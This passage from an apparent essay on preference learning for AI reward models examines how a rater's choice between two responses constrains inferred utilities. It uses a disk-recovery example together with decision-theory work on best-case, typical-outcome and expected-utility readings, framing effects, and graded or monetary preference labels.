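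*Defining Relative Likelihood in Partially-Ordered Preferential Structures*, a 1997 paper by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, studies "better for each" for incomplete rankings, mainly rankings of likelihood. One set of possible worlds counts as more likely than another if, for every world in the second set, the first contains a more likely one. Halpern remarks that reading the ranking as preference seems to give much the same properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the rule in terms of preference.

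With an incomplete ranking, two natural definitions of "strictly better" can give different results. Under the first, one set of outcomes is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse is not true. Under the second, it must contain a strictly better counterpart for each outcome in the other set. Suppose the ranking does not compare recovering the photos with recovering the records, and one response could recover either while another could recover only the photos. The response that could recover either is better under the first definition, because it matches the other on the photos and the other has nothing to match the records. It is not better under the second, because neither of its outcomes is strictly better than recovering the photos.

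Under the first definition, adding an outcome that the rater can't compare with the rest therefore helps a response. Oddly, the response with two possible outcomes beats both "photos only" and "records only", but it can't beat another response that might bring either, because the two have the same possible outcomes. Halpern proved that the two definitions agree whenever the ranking is complete, and concentrated on the second.

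Infinite sets cause a further problem. In an endless chain where each world ranks above the last, every world has a better one in the same set, so the set would be better than itself. Halpern adapted a fix from the philosopher David Lewis, which also requires that nothing in the other set ranks above the better counterpart. No world in the endless chain meets that condition.

Halpern's relation suits likelihood better than preference, although the mathematics is the same. The relation is *orderly*, which means that if one set ranks above another, it still does after we add worlds to the first or remove worlds from the second. This makes sense for likelihood, since extra ways for something to happen can't make it less likely. For preferences, it means that a safe response ranked above another stays above it even if we add total loss to the safe response's possible outcomes.

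Even when worlds are ranked by likelihood, Halpern's rule can disagree with probability. If one world is more likely than each of a thousand others, the rule ranks it as more likely than all thousand together, although their probabilities can add up to more than its own. Halpern therefore suggests reading the relation as "much more likely".

### A change of rule or a change in the ranking

The same rater might compare best cases for one prompt and worst cases for another. Chang proved that a learner can't always keep a single rule and treat this difference as a change in how the rater ranks outcomes.

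The proof covers rules that rank single-outcome sets the way the rater ranks the outcomes in them. Suppose that applying one such rule to an altered ranking always gave the same results as applying another such rule to the original ranking. For single-outcome sets, each rule returns the ranking it was given, so the altered ranking must be the same as the original. The two rules then give the same results from the same ranking for all sets, which makes them the same rule.

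This proof depends on comparisons between outcomes that are certain to occur, and preference datasets may contain few of those comparisons. From the choice of A over B alone, a learner could equally well infer that the rater compares best cases and ranks the outcomes correctly, or that the rater compares worst cases and would rather lose all the files than keep half. A developer could settle this by asking whether the rater would rather be certain to lose all the files or certain to keep half, but few would think to ask because the answer is so obvious.

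### The Asian disease problem

Chang's motivating example is an experiment on how wording affects choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the first. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the second.

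Everyone presumably ranks the outcomes the same way, with 600 survivors above 200 and 200 above none. On Chang's account, the wording changed how people used that ranking to compare the options. People who read about survival compared the worst cases, where 200 survivors are better than none, while people who read about deaths compared the best cases, where 600 survivors are better than 200.

The wording of AI responses can vary in a similar way. A response can describe copying the disk first as saving most of the files or as losing some, and developers can also word their question to raters differently. If wording can change which rule raters follow, a learner that assumes a fixed rule will wrongly treat some of those changes as facts about utility.

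Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal without assuming that people switch rules. Under their *prospect theory*, people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters less than the one before. They also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too low for moderate and high probabilities. The words "will be saved" set the reference point at 600 deaths, while "will die" sets it at zero deaths.

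Let the value of saving $n$ people be $\sqrt{n}$ and the value of losing them $-\sqrt{n}$, and leave the probabilities as they are. Saving 200 for certain is worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain programme has the higher value. When the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, 400 certain deaths are worth $-20$ and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth $-16.3$, so the gamble has the higher value. Unlike a worst-case comparison, this calculation takes the probabilities into account. A person who compared only the worst cases would take the certain 200 even if the other programme had a 99 percent chance of saving everyone.

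Later data suggest that many people don't switch. The two original groups contained different people, so comparing them can't show how many individuals would reverse their choice. Li and Liu, in *Individual differences in a switch from risk-averse preferences for gains*, gave both versions to each of 200 undergraduates. Only 33 percent reversed in the usual direction, and 8 percent reversed in the other. The other 59 percent chose consistently, and most of them chose the certain programme both times. In Chang's terms, these students made the same kind of comparison under both wordings.

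The size of the effect varies too. In *Online panels in social science research*, the results from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were fairly close to the original figures. When they read about lives saved, 74 percent chose the certain programme, and when they read about deaths, 59 percent chose the gamble. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested 1,697 American adults on four such problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, they took the gamble in 24 percent of choices about gains and 48 percent of choices about losses.

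DeKay mainly asked whether the effect comes from incomplete descriptions. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader may take it to mean at least 200. Likewise, a reader may take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The two wordings would then describe different outcomes, and people could reverse their choice without changing the rule they choose by. When DeKay's options spelled out both parts, the gap shrank from 24 percentage points to 10. People then chose the gamble 25 percent of the time for gains and 35 percent for losses. Incomplete descriptions seem to explain much of the effect, but some of it remains.

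Another rival, *fuzzy-trace theory*, holds that people reduce numbers to categories, which depend on the wording. In terms of lives saved, the certain programme saves some people and the gamble saves some or none, so the best cases tie and the certain programme has the better worst case. In terms of deaths, some people die under the certain programme and some or none die under the gamble, so the worst cases tie and the gamble has the better best case. Applying the Egli-Milner rule to these categories is therefore enough to produce the reversal. But fuzzy-trace theory predicts no effect when both options are complete, and DeKay still found one.

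Rules that ignore probability also fit some of Tversky and Kahneman's results about money. In one group, 78 percent preferred a certain \$30 to an 80 percent chance of \$45. In another, 58 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of \$45 to a 25 percent chance of \$30. Someone who compares worst cases and uses best cases to break ties would make both majority choices. They would take the certain \$30 because the alternative could pay nothing. In the second choice, both gambles could pay nothing, so they would take the one with the larger prize. But they would still choose that gamble if its chance of paying fell to one in a thousand.

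Changing only the probabilities is therefore a better test, and the evidence is mixed. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* reports a gambling task in which wording affected choices when the chance of winning was high but not when it was low. A switch between best-case and worst-case comparison would produce the same effect at both probabilities. Yet the disease problem produces a strong effect even when the chance of a gain is low. The paper suggests that this is because the wording of the risky option also changes in the disease problem, but not in the gambling task.

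## Third reading: the typical outcome is better

The rules in the second reading could not separate A from C, because they ignored how likely each outcome was. A rater who picks A over B may mean that what usually happens after A is better than what usually happens after B. Most disks are sound, so A usually recovers all the files and B usually recovers most of them. This reading compares one outcome of each response and uses probability only to choose which ones.

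"Typical" can mean three different things:

- **Most plausible:** the outcome the rater expects by default, given what they know.
- **Nearest to the actual world:** the outcome that would follow if the user took the advice and the world otherwise differed as little as possible.
- **Median:** the middle outcome, once we line up the possible outcomes from worst to best and weight each by its probability. Other quantiles pick a point lower or higher in the line.

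The most likely outcome, the median outcome and the outcome in the nearest world can differ. Suppose a response has a 40% chance of losing everything, a 30% chance of saving half the files and a 30% chance of saving most of them. Its most likely outcome is total loss, but its median outcome is saving half the files. The outcome in the nearest world depends on the condition of this user's disk, so it could be any of the three.

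### Ranking worlds by normality

*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) presents a logic for software that acts for a user who can't supply exact probabilities or utilities. The logic ranks possible worlds twice, once by preference and once by normality. "If it is cloudy, it rains" then means that it rains in all the most normal cloudy worlds.

Boutilier uses an umbrella to show why an agent needs both rankings. The agent knows that the day is cloudy, and its user would most like a dry day with no umbrella to carry. An agent with only the preference ranking would consider the best cloudy world, where no rain falls, and leave the umbrella at home. Boutilier's agent proceeds differently:

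1. It adds its default conclusions to what it knows, so it now expects rain.
2. It keeps the facts it can't change, such as the rain, and sets aside those it can.
3. It finds the most preferred worlds that fit the remaining facts, and acts to bring one about. It takes the umbrella.

People's statements can depend on defaults in the same way. Someone who says "I want my umbrella if it's raining" might prefer to drive and need no umbrella, but usually can't get a car. Boutilier calls this an *expected preference*. A listener who took the statement to be about the best rainy worlds would wrongly conclude that the speaker prefers walking. A listener who already knew that the speaker prefers driving could infer that they usually have to walk. The choice of A is ambiguous in a similar way, since it depends on both a belief that most disks are sound and a preference for full recovery.

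The phrase *ceteris paribus* can also mean "other things being normal", which matches this reading. In an example from van Benthem and colleagues, a person prefers red wine to white except with fish. If "normal" means a meal without fish, the preference compares red and white wine only at such meals and doesn't cover meals with fish. The equality sense in the first reading would require the same preference at every kind of meal. If "normal" means that the disk isn't broken, both false inequalities about total loss disappear, because A loses the files only on broken disks. The logic doesn't determine what is normal, so van Benthem and colleagues leave that to the modeller or to an added ranking of worlds by plausibility.

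*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) gives each agent two rankings of worlds, one by plausibility and one by desirability. To form a *realistic* preference between two options, the agent compares them only within its most plausible worlds. If several worlds tie for most plausible, an optimistic agent compares the best of them for each option, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst.

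This definition needs a change before it fits choices between responses, because it selects the most plausible worlds before dividing them by option. Suppose a rater thinks the user will probably follow B. Then the user follows A in none of the most plausible worlds. The optimistic version ranks B above A and the pessimistic version ranks A above B, regardless of how good the outcomes are. A learner should therefore find the most plausible outcomes of each response separately. Lorini defines conditional belief in a similar way, using the most plausible worlds where a given statement is true.

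### Picturing one world for each option

Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Preference Based on Reasons*, start from someone deciding whether to install a fire alarm. This person pictures their home with an alarm and the same furniture, cat and fireplace, then compares it with the home they have. A *selection function* $s$ does the picturing. Given the current world $w$ and an option, it returns one world in which the person takes that option. The person prefers A to B when

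$$u(s(w,A)) > u(s(w,B))$$

Osherson and Weinstein score each world on several scales, such as safety and cost, and on a combined scale. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) keeps the selection function but uses a single "all things considered" ranking.

The idea comes from Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory of conditionals, which evaluates "if" statements in a world similar to the actual one. *Quantified preference logic* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2018) relaxes the theory because some options have no most similar world. For example, if winter ended earlier than last year, it could always have ended slightly closer to last year's date. A person can still picture a winter that is a week shorter, so the selected world only needs to be a salient one, which the paper describes as the situation that comes to mind.

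Similarity and salience can select different outcomes for A. If this user's disk is broken, it is also broken in the most similar world where the user follows A, so A's outcome is total loss even though nobody knows it yet. Under the salience version, the outcome depends on what the rater pictures, and a rater whose own disk died last week may picture total loss even if this user's disk is fine. The label doesn't record which world the rater had in mind.

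The selection function avoids the worst mistake of the first reading. Osherson and Weinstein consider a condition called *regularity*: if the function selects a world from a large set, and that world also belongs to a smaller set within it, the function selects the same world from the smaller set. They prove that, under regularity, if buying a Ford or a Chevy is better than buying a Toyota, then buying at least one of the two is better than buying the Toyota. Von Wright's rule for "or" would require both to be better. For the disk, the weaker rule implies that at least one of full recovery and total loss is better than B's selected outcome. A learner can accept this without ranking total loss above anything.

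For simplicity, they define utility on scales that already factor in probabilities, so the alarm's safety score allows for the chance that it fails. If we used such scales here, the score for a single pictured world would also reflect all the other outcomes, and this reading would turn into the fourth one. Here $u$ therefore scores only the outcome the rater pictures.

### The median and other quantiles

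Manski (1988), in *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty*, introduced a model of a person who compares options at a fixed quantile of their outcomes. Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025), in *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, adapted it to voting methods that pick winners partly by chance. Their agent has a ranking of outcomes and a number $h$, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The agent judges each lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with probabilities, by one *representative* outcome $o$, which satisfies

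$$P(\text{worse than } o) \;\le\; h \;<\; P(o \text{ or worse})$$

With $h = 0.5$ the representative is the median, and with $h = 0$ it is the worst possible outcome. A higher $h$ makes the agent more willing to take risks.

Suppose an agent ranks $a$ above $b$ and $b$ above $c$. The first lottery gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the second gives 1/3, 0 and 2/3. At $h = 1/2$ the representatives are $b$ and $c$, so the agent prefers the first lottery. At $h = 2/3$ they are $b$ and $a$, so the agent prefers the second. From $h = 3/4$ upwards both are $a$, so the agent is indifferent.

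Caragiannis and colleagues also proved that one lottery has a representative at least as good as the other's for every quantile $h$ exactly when it *stochastically dominates* the other, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level or better. Response A dominates C in this sense, but neither A nor B dominates the other. Requiring agreement at every quantile would therefore be too strict to describe the rater's choice of A over B.

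### Why raters might compare typical outcomes

It is much easier to imagine one course of events for each of two plans than to list every possibility with its probability. A rater comparing two pieces of advice may likewise imagine only one course of events for each. If so, the choice shows only which of those two the rater prefers, and it gives a learner no basis for conclusions about other outcomes.

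This reading also requires only an ordering of outcomes, which takes far less work to obtain than numerical utilities. Boutilier notes that fully calibrating utilities takes at least as many questions as there are possible worlds, and 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million worlds. A learner can compare medians with an ordering alone, and Manski points out in a 1986 working paper that the model's predictions stay the same under any rescaling of utility that preserves the order. Unlikely outcomes that both responses share cause a contradiction in the first reading but not in this one.

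There is little direct evidence that raters picture one outcome per response. Osherson and Weinstein call their account a rough idealisation of actual decision making and support it with examples, not experiments. Tversky and Kahneman's results, described under the second reading, allow an indirect test, and comparing medians predicts them poorly. The 80 percent chance of \$45 has a median of \$45, so a person who compared medians would take it over the certain \$30, but most people took the \$30. In the disease problem, the median result of the gamble is that nobody survives, so the same person would choose the certain programme under both wordings. Most people chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths.

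Ranking options by a quantile below 0.2 would explain the choice of \$30, but it would also favour the certain programme under both wordings. However, these experiments state every probability. A rater has to imagine the consequences of a response without such help, and may simplify more.

### What the choice of A teaches

On the most plausible outcome or the median, the choice of A over B gives a single inequality:

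$$u(\text{full}) > u(\text{most})$$

This is true, and it is consistent with 12 of the 24 possible rankings, including the correct one. It implies nothing about total loss. The learner would draw the same conclusion whether the disk held a few holiday photos or the only copy of a hospital's patient records.

C also typically ends in full recovery, with probability 0.6, so the learner picks C over B. If it compares medians, it picks such gambles until the chance of total loss passes one half. This is an improvement on best-case comparison, which had no such limit. But the learner still can't explain why a rater would pick A over C, because both typically end in full recovery.

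Boutilier recognised the danger and illustrated it with the example of crossing a freeway. A person who runs across normally reaches the other side safely. An agent that treats this as certain will run, because running is five minutes faster than using the crosswalk.

Boutilier then worked out when the method is safe. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that the default beliefs are wrong, and $\Delta$ the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The agent's choice then falls short of the best available average utility by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$. If $\delta$ is the smallest gap between neighbouring outcomes in the ranking, the choice is at least as good on average as any action the method rejects whenever

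$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\Delta$$

In the disk example, $\delta$ is 20 and $\Delta$ is 100, so the condition holds as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most one in six. Choosing A meets the condition because only one disk in ten is broken, but choosing C doesn't, because it fails four times in ten. If total loss had a utility of $-1{,}000$ instead of 0, the limit would fall to one in 56, and A would fail the test too. To apply this condition, the learner would need to know how bad total loss is, which it can't infer from the choice of A.

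Relying on defaults also hides the value of checking them. Boutilier counts an observation as worthwhile if it could change the agent's decision, but considers only facts that the default beliefs leave open. An agent that assumes the disk is sound would see no benefit in a response that advises testing it first.

### Separate rules for disasters

A developer could keep this reading for ordinary outcomes and add rules about rare disasters. *Qualitative Decision Theory* (Tan and Pearl, 1994) offers a precedent with a framework that lets an agent consider surprising worlds if they are extremely good or bad.

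Such a rule has to apply directly to the unlikely outcomes. Boutilier's logic can express a strict preference, for example that every world where the files survive is better than every world where they don't. Adding this preference would not stop an agent from choosing C, because the files survive in C's typical outcome and the agent never considers C's other outcomes.

The developer must also decide how much risk to allow. A ban on any chance of total loss would rule out A, which the rater chose. Limiting that chance to 0.2 would allow A and exclude C, but nothing in the comparison of A with B supports that number, and the same limit would be reckless for advice about drug doses. The developer therefore needs a list of disasters and a separate limit for each, which means supplying the trade-off between likelihood and severity that was supposed to be learned from the comparisons. Somebody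 also has to estimate the chance of each disaster, which requires the kind of speculation that led OpenAI to drop its question about potential harm.

### A lower quantile

The other remedy is to compare outcomes below the median. If the learner already ranks the four outcomes correctly, each quantile gives these results:

| Quantile $h$ | A or B? | C or B? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | B | B | Tie |
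| From 0.1 to just below 0.4 | A | B | A |
| 0.4 or above | A | C | Tie |

Any quantile in the middle row matches the rater's choice of A over B and reverses the choice of C. At $h = 0.25$, for example, the representative outcome of C is total loss, while that of A is still full recovery. The learner can now also explain a preference for A over C, and correctly infer from it that full recovery is better than total loss. It still has to learn from other comparisons that total loss is worse than recovering most of the files, because the choice of A over B doesn't show this at $h = 0.25$ either.

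But a quantile of 0.25 ignores any disaster with a probability of 0.25 or less. To account for a disaster with a probability of 0.01, the learner needs $h$ below 0.01, and at that level A's representative outcome is total loss. A learner that knows only that most files are better than half would then conclude from the choice of A that total loss is better than half the files, the same mistake that worst-case comparison makes. At $h = 0$ the two methods are identical. Rostek (2009) notes in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that worst-case comparison discards everything about the probabilities except which outcomes are possible.

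The quantile could instead vary with the prompt, perhaps 0.25 for one about a disk of holiday photos and 0.001 for one about a drug dose. But whoever sets it would have to know how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and an ordering of outcomes shows only that it ranks last.

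## Fourth reading: the probability-weighted average is better

An average, unlike a median, takes account of how much worse one outcome is than another. On this reading, a rater who picks A over B prefers the response with the higher expected utility:

$$\sum_o p(o \mid A)\,u(o) \;>\; \sum_o p(o \mid B)\,u(o)$$

With the utilities assumed for the disk, A averages 90, B averages 74 and C averages 60. This reading explains the choice of A over B, and it ranks C, the harsher repair command, below both. But the learner has to infer those utilities from choices.

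### Four conditions on preferences

Few people calculate averages when they choose, so it may seem odd to infer one from a choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that the inference doesn't depend on any calculation. It depends on whether a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out:

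- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** someone who finds a first gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, finds the first at least as good as the third.
- **Continuity:** if one outcome lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
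- **Independence:** if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, when both come with the same alternative.

A person meets all four conditions exactly when some utility function gives a higher average to whichever of two gambles they prefer. That function is unique once we choose a zero point and a unit.

Continuity lets us assign numerical utilities to outcomes. Suppose full recovery has utility 100 and total loss has utility 0. If a rater finds recovering half the files for certain as good as an even chance of full recovery or total loss, then recovering half the files has utility 50. Continuity also implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, can be worth taking. Many people who deny that any chance of their own death is worth taking for \$10 would still cross a street to pick up a \$10 bill, which carries a small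 risk of being killed.

Independence removes a difficulty with the first reading, which required an outcome possible under both responses to be better than itself. Suppose 30 percent of users would ignore the advice and end up in the same position whichever response they got. Their outcomes add the same amount to both averages, so the comparison depends only on the other 70 percent.

### Probabilities that nobody has stated

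Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have given probabilities, but a rater has to judge how likely a disk is to be broken. Leonard Savage extended their result to such cases in 1954. He treated an option as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, as the table in the introduction does for A and B. If a person's preferences between such options meet Savage's six conditions, those preferences determine a single set of probabilities as well as the utilities.

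This result requires the rater to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even advice that would rescue every file on a broken disk and destroy every file on a sound one. It also requires that the choice of option not change how likely the states are. The disk's condition when the user asked meets this requirement, but whether the user follows the advice may not, because that can depend on which advice is given.

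Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, drops both requirements. Jeffrey treated options, states and outcomes alike as propositions, meaning things that can be true or false. A proposition is as desirable as the average of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true:

$$\mathrm{Des}(p) = \sum_i \mathrm{Des}(p_i)\, P(p_i \mid p)$$

This rule fits responses well because "The AI tells this user to run a repair command now" is a proposition that can come true in several ways: the user runs the command on a sound disk, runs it on a broken one, or gets nervous and does nothing. If 40 percent of users who receive A do nothing and end up with half their files, A's desirability is $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 50 = 74$, the same as B's if everyone follows B. A rater who expects this will see no reason to prefer A, even though A is better advice for anyone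 who follows it.

Jeffrey's rule also avoids two problems from earlier readings. Splitting full recovery into "recovered today" and "recovered tomorrow" changed the counting rule's result, but under Jeffrey's rule the two parts average back to the original value. Von Wright's rule for "or" required both full recovery and total loss to beat B's outcomes, while Jeffrey's theory requires only that "full recovery or total loss" fall between full recovery and total loss in desirability.

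The rule is awkward in one respect because it treats a response as evidence. If an AI recommends copying the disk only when the error log looks bad, then that advice is evidence that the disk is in bad condition. This lowers the average for B, even though giving the advice did no harm. Philosophers developed causal decision theory to deal with cases like this. In the rest of the disk example, the user follows the advice and the advice reveals nothing about the disk.

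### What the choice of A teaches

The choice of A over B gives the learner one inequality:

$$0.9\,u(\text{full}) + 0.1\,u(\text{loss}) \;>\; 0.8\,u(\text{most}) + 0.2\,u(\text{half})$$

The inequality is linear, since each utility appears once, multiplied by a probability. If the learner already has the other three utilities, it becomes $90 + 0.1\,u(\text{loss}) > 74$, so total loss must be worth more than $-160$. C beats B only if total loss is worth more than 35. The choice of A is compatible with values on either side of 35, so it doesn't determine whether C beats B. All the earlier readings that could rank C against B from this one choice ranked C first.

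The learner can infer only that the rater doesn't consider total loss catastrophic; the rater may not consider it bad at all. Of the 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, 18 remain possible, including some with total loss at the top. Comparing medians leaves only 12, so averaging reveals less about the order of the outcomes, but it limits the sizes of their utilities. Under averaging, the choice also depends on what is at stake. If the disk held a hospital's only patient records and losing them had a utility of $-1{,}000$, A would average $-10$ and the rater would pick B.

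The choice between A and B is informative because neither response stochastically dominates the other, as noted in the third reading. A is more likely to bring full recovery (0.9 against 0), while B is more likely to save at least half the files (1 against 0.9). People who rank the outcomes the same way can therefore disagree about A and B, so the rater's choice gives some information beyond their ranking. A dominates C, so everyone who prefers full recovery to total loss will pick A over C, however strong that preference is.

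### Narrowing the utilities down

More choices give more inequalities, which can be shown on a graph. Let total loss have utility 0, half the files $h$, most files $m$, and full recovery 100. The order of the outcomes alone implies that $0 < h < m < 100$, which is a triangle on a graph of $m$ against $h$. Each choice corresponds to a straight line across the triangle and rules out the points on one side of it.

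| Choice | What it implies | Share of the triangle ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | Nothing new | None |
| A over B | $0.8m + 0.2h < 90$ | 5% |
| B over C | $0.8m + 0.2h > 60$ | 45% |

The true point, $m = 80$ and $h = 50$, lies in the half that remains. With more kinds of outcome, the triangle becomes a *polyhedron*, a flat-faced solid with one dimension for each unknown utility, and each choice cuts off part of it.

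Market researchers already choose their questions this way. In the polyhedral method, they cut the polyhedron according to a customer's comparison of two products, then look for a question that would cut what remains roughly in half. One criterion is that neither option should dominate the other. By that standard, asking a rater about B and C is far more useful than asking about A and B.

Earlier versions of the method did not guarantee that the polyhedron would shrink to a point. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) provide that guarantee in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* by choosing the cuts before the questions. They first choose a set of cuts at right angles to one another, through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron, and then construct questions, including pairs of lotteries, whose answers make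 exactly those cuts. As a result, the polyhedron's width shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each round. The proof assumes that people never answer by mistake, and a single mistaken answer would permanently discard the true utilities.

People do make mistakes, or at least change their minds. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people facing the same risky choice again repeat their answer only about 75 to 85 percent of the time. They therefore put average utilities into the logistic formula that Bradley and Terry used for scores:

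$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{EU}(A) - \mathrm{EU}(B)}{s}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}$ is the average utility and $s$ measures how erratic the rater is. If $s$ is 16, the gap of 16 between A and B means the rater picks A 73 percent of the time. A choice now makes some utilities less likely without ruling any out, and the learner looks for the utilities that best explain all the choices together. Chen and Liu prove that the estimate approaches the true utility function as choices accumulate, if the lotteries are varied enough. They tested the method on a simulated investor.

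We can't estimate $u$ and $s$ separately from the choices alone. Doubling every utility and doubling $s$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a steady rater with mild preferences looks the same as an erratic one with strong preferences. This matters when a developer pools data from many raters, but it doesn't affect which response is best for a single rater.

### Why sure things reveal less

Suppose instead that raters compared only outcomes that were certain to happen. Their answers could rank all four outcomes, but more comparisons would never show how large the gaps between them were. A rater with utilities of 100, 80, 50 and 0 would give the same answers as a second rater with utilities of 100, 99, 98 and 0. Yet B averages 98.8 for the second rater, who would therefore pick B over A. Changing the utilities without changing their order leaves the ranking the same, but it can change which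 response has the higher average.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, used this to derive a result about how many choices a learner needs. They consider someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing the right answer, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability that the patient is having one. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of $c$, and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of $1-c$. The doctor minimizes expected loss by treating whenever $q$ is at least $c$, so the probability at which the doctor starts treating reveals how they weigh the two mistakes.

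The same reasoning works for the disk if we leave worn disks aside. Let $q$ be the chance that the disk is broken. A is better by 20 on a sound disk and worse by 50 on a broken one, so a rater should switch from A to B when $q$ reaches $20/70$, or about 0.29. A learner that observes the switch at that point can infer that the loss on a broken disk is 2.5 times the gain on a sound one. A rater who could see the disk would pick A for sound disks and B for broken ones, whatever the ratio.

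Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to locate the switching point depends on how many of them fall near it. If $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions locate the point to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough. Their result still holds for some kinds of poor judgement, such as when a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, although the learner needs more data if it isn't told what the doctor ignored. The result assumes that the learner is given $q$ for each case and that the person minimises average loss.

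This gives developers a reason to keep prompts where raters face real uncertainty. NVIDIA's annotators skipped requests for medical, legal and financial advice, where a choice could reveal how raters weigh a likely benefit against an unlikely disaster.

### Asking how strongly

Developers could also ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to the other, or use a substitute measure. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) motivates its method with an AI that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good and occasionally catastrophic. The method starts from a signal that might indicate the strength of a preference, such as how quickly a rater answered. Because some raters are faster than others, it compares the signal only within groups, such as all the choices made by one rater. It then trains the reward model to score two responses further apart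 when the signal ranks the preference between them as stronger.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals on MultiPref, a set of text comparisons in which four annotators judged each pair:

- **Agreement among the annotators** raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry.
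- **The strength annotators stated**, "slight" or "clear", added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- **Response time** did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in other fields.

Response time may work better for simpler tasks. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that it clearly improved learning from comparisons of images.

Agreement among annotators helps predict choices, but it is a doubtful measure of utility. Four annotators may all prefer a response because it lacks a spelling mistake, yet split two against two over a risky medical suggestion. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits reward models to graded labels directly and predicts the grade to within one level about 85 percent of the time. The grades therefore follow a pattern, but that doesn't make them utilities.

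Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people to value responses in money. They first proved that rankings of responses can't always identify the better model. Suppose one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another. Two people may agree on which response is better for each prompt but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their rankings are identical, so any method that uses only rankings must pick the same model for both people, and that model is wrong for one of them.

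Whitfill and Slocum then collected over 25,000 judgements from five labellers, who stated how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. This took 6 to 10 percent longer per item than choosing alone. They used the amounts in a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a small test where labellers could also say which of two models they preferred overall, using the amounts led to the preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for choices alone. After full training on the real data, the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often. The version trained on amounts did better on the cases labellers valued most and worse on matters of style.

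A money judgement would turn the disk inequality into an equation. If a rater values the step from B to A at 16 units of utility, then $90 + 0.1\,u(\text{loss}) - 74 = 16$, which puts total loss at 0, and the learner correctly ranks C below B. But the answer has to be precise, because total loss has only a 0.1 chance under A, so any error in the stated amount is ten times as large in the estimated utility of total loss. A rater who said 20 would put total loss at 40, and the learner would pick C. The labellers also never had to pay, and the amounts people state often differ from what they spend.

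The impossibility proof assumes that each response is valuable in itself, with no link between prompts. A learner that knew the outcome distributions could link prompts, because the same outcomes recur across them. It could then infer how strongly people prefer one outcome to another from plain choices between gambles, as Chen and Liu do. Whitfill and Slocum themselves suggest collecting such data through lottery choices in future.

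### When raters break the rules

Everything so far assumes that raters meet the four conditions, and people often violate independence. Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in 1953. In the Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, risky | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$2,400 |
| First pair, safe | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$2,400 |
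| Second pair, risky | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$0 |
| Second pair, safe | \$2,400 | \$2,400 | \$0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first pair and the risky one in the second. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both options, and without that column the two pairs are identical. The first choice implies that $0.34\,u(2400)$ exceeds $0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$, and the second implies the reverse. No utilities satisfy both inequalities, so a learner that cuts a polyhedron with both is left with an empty set.

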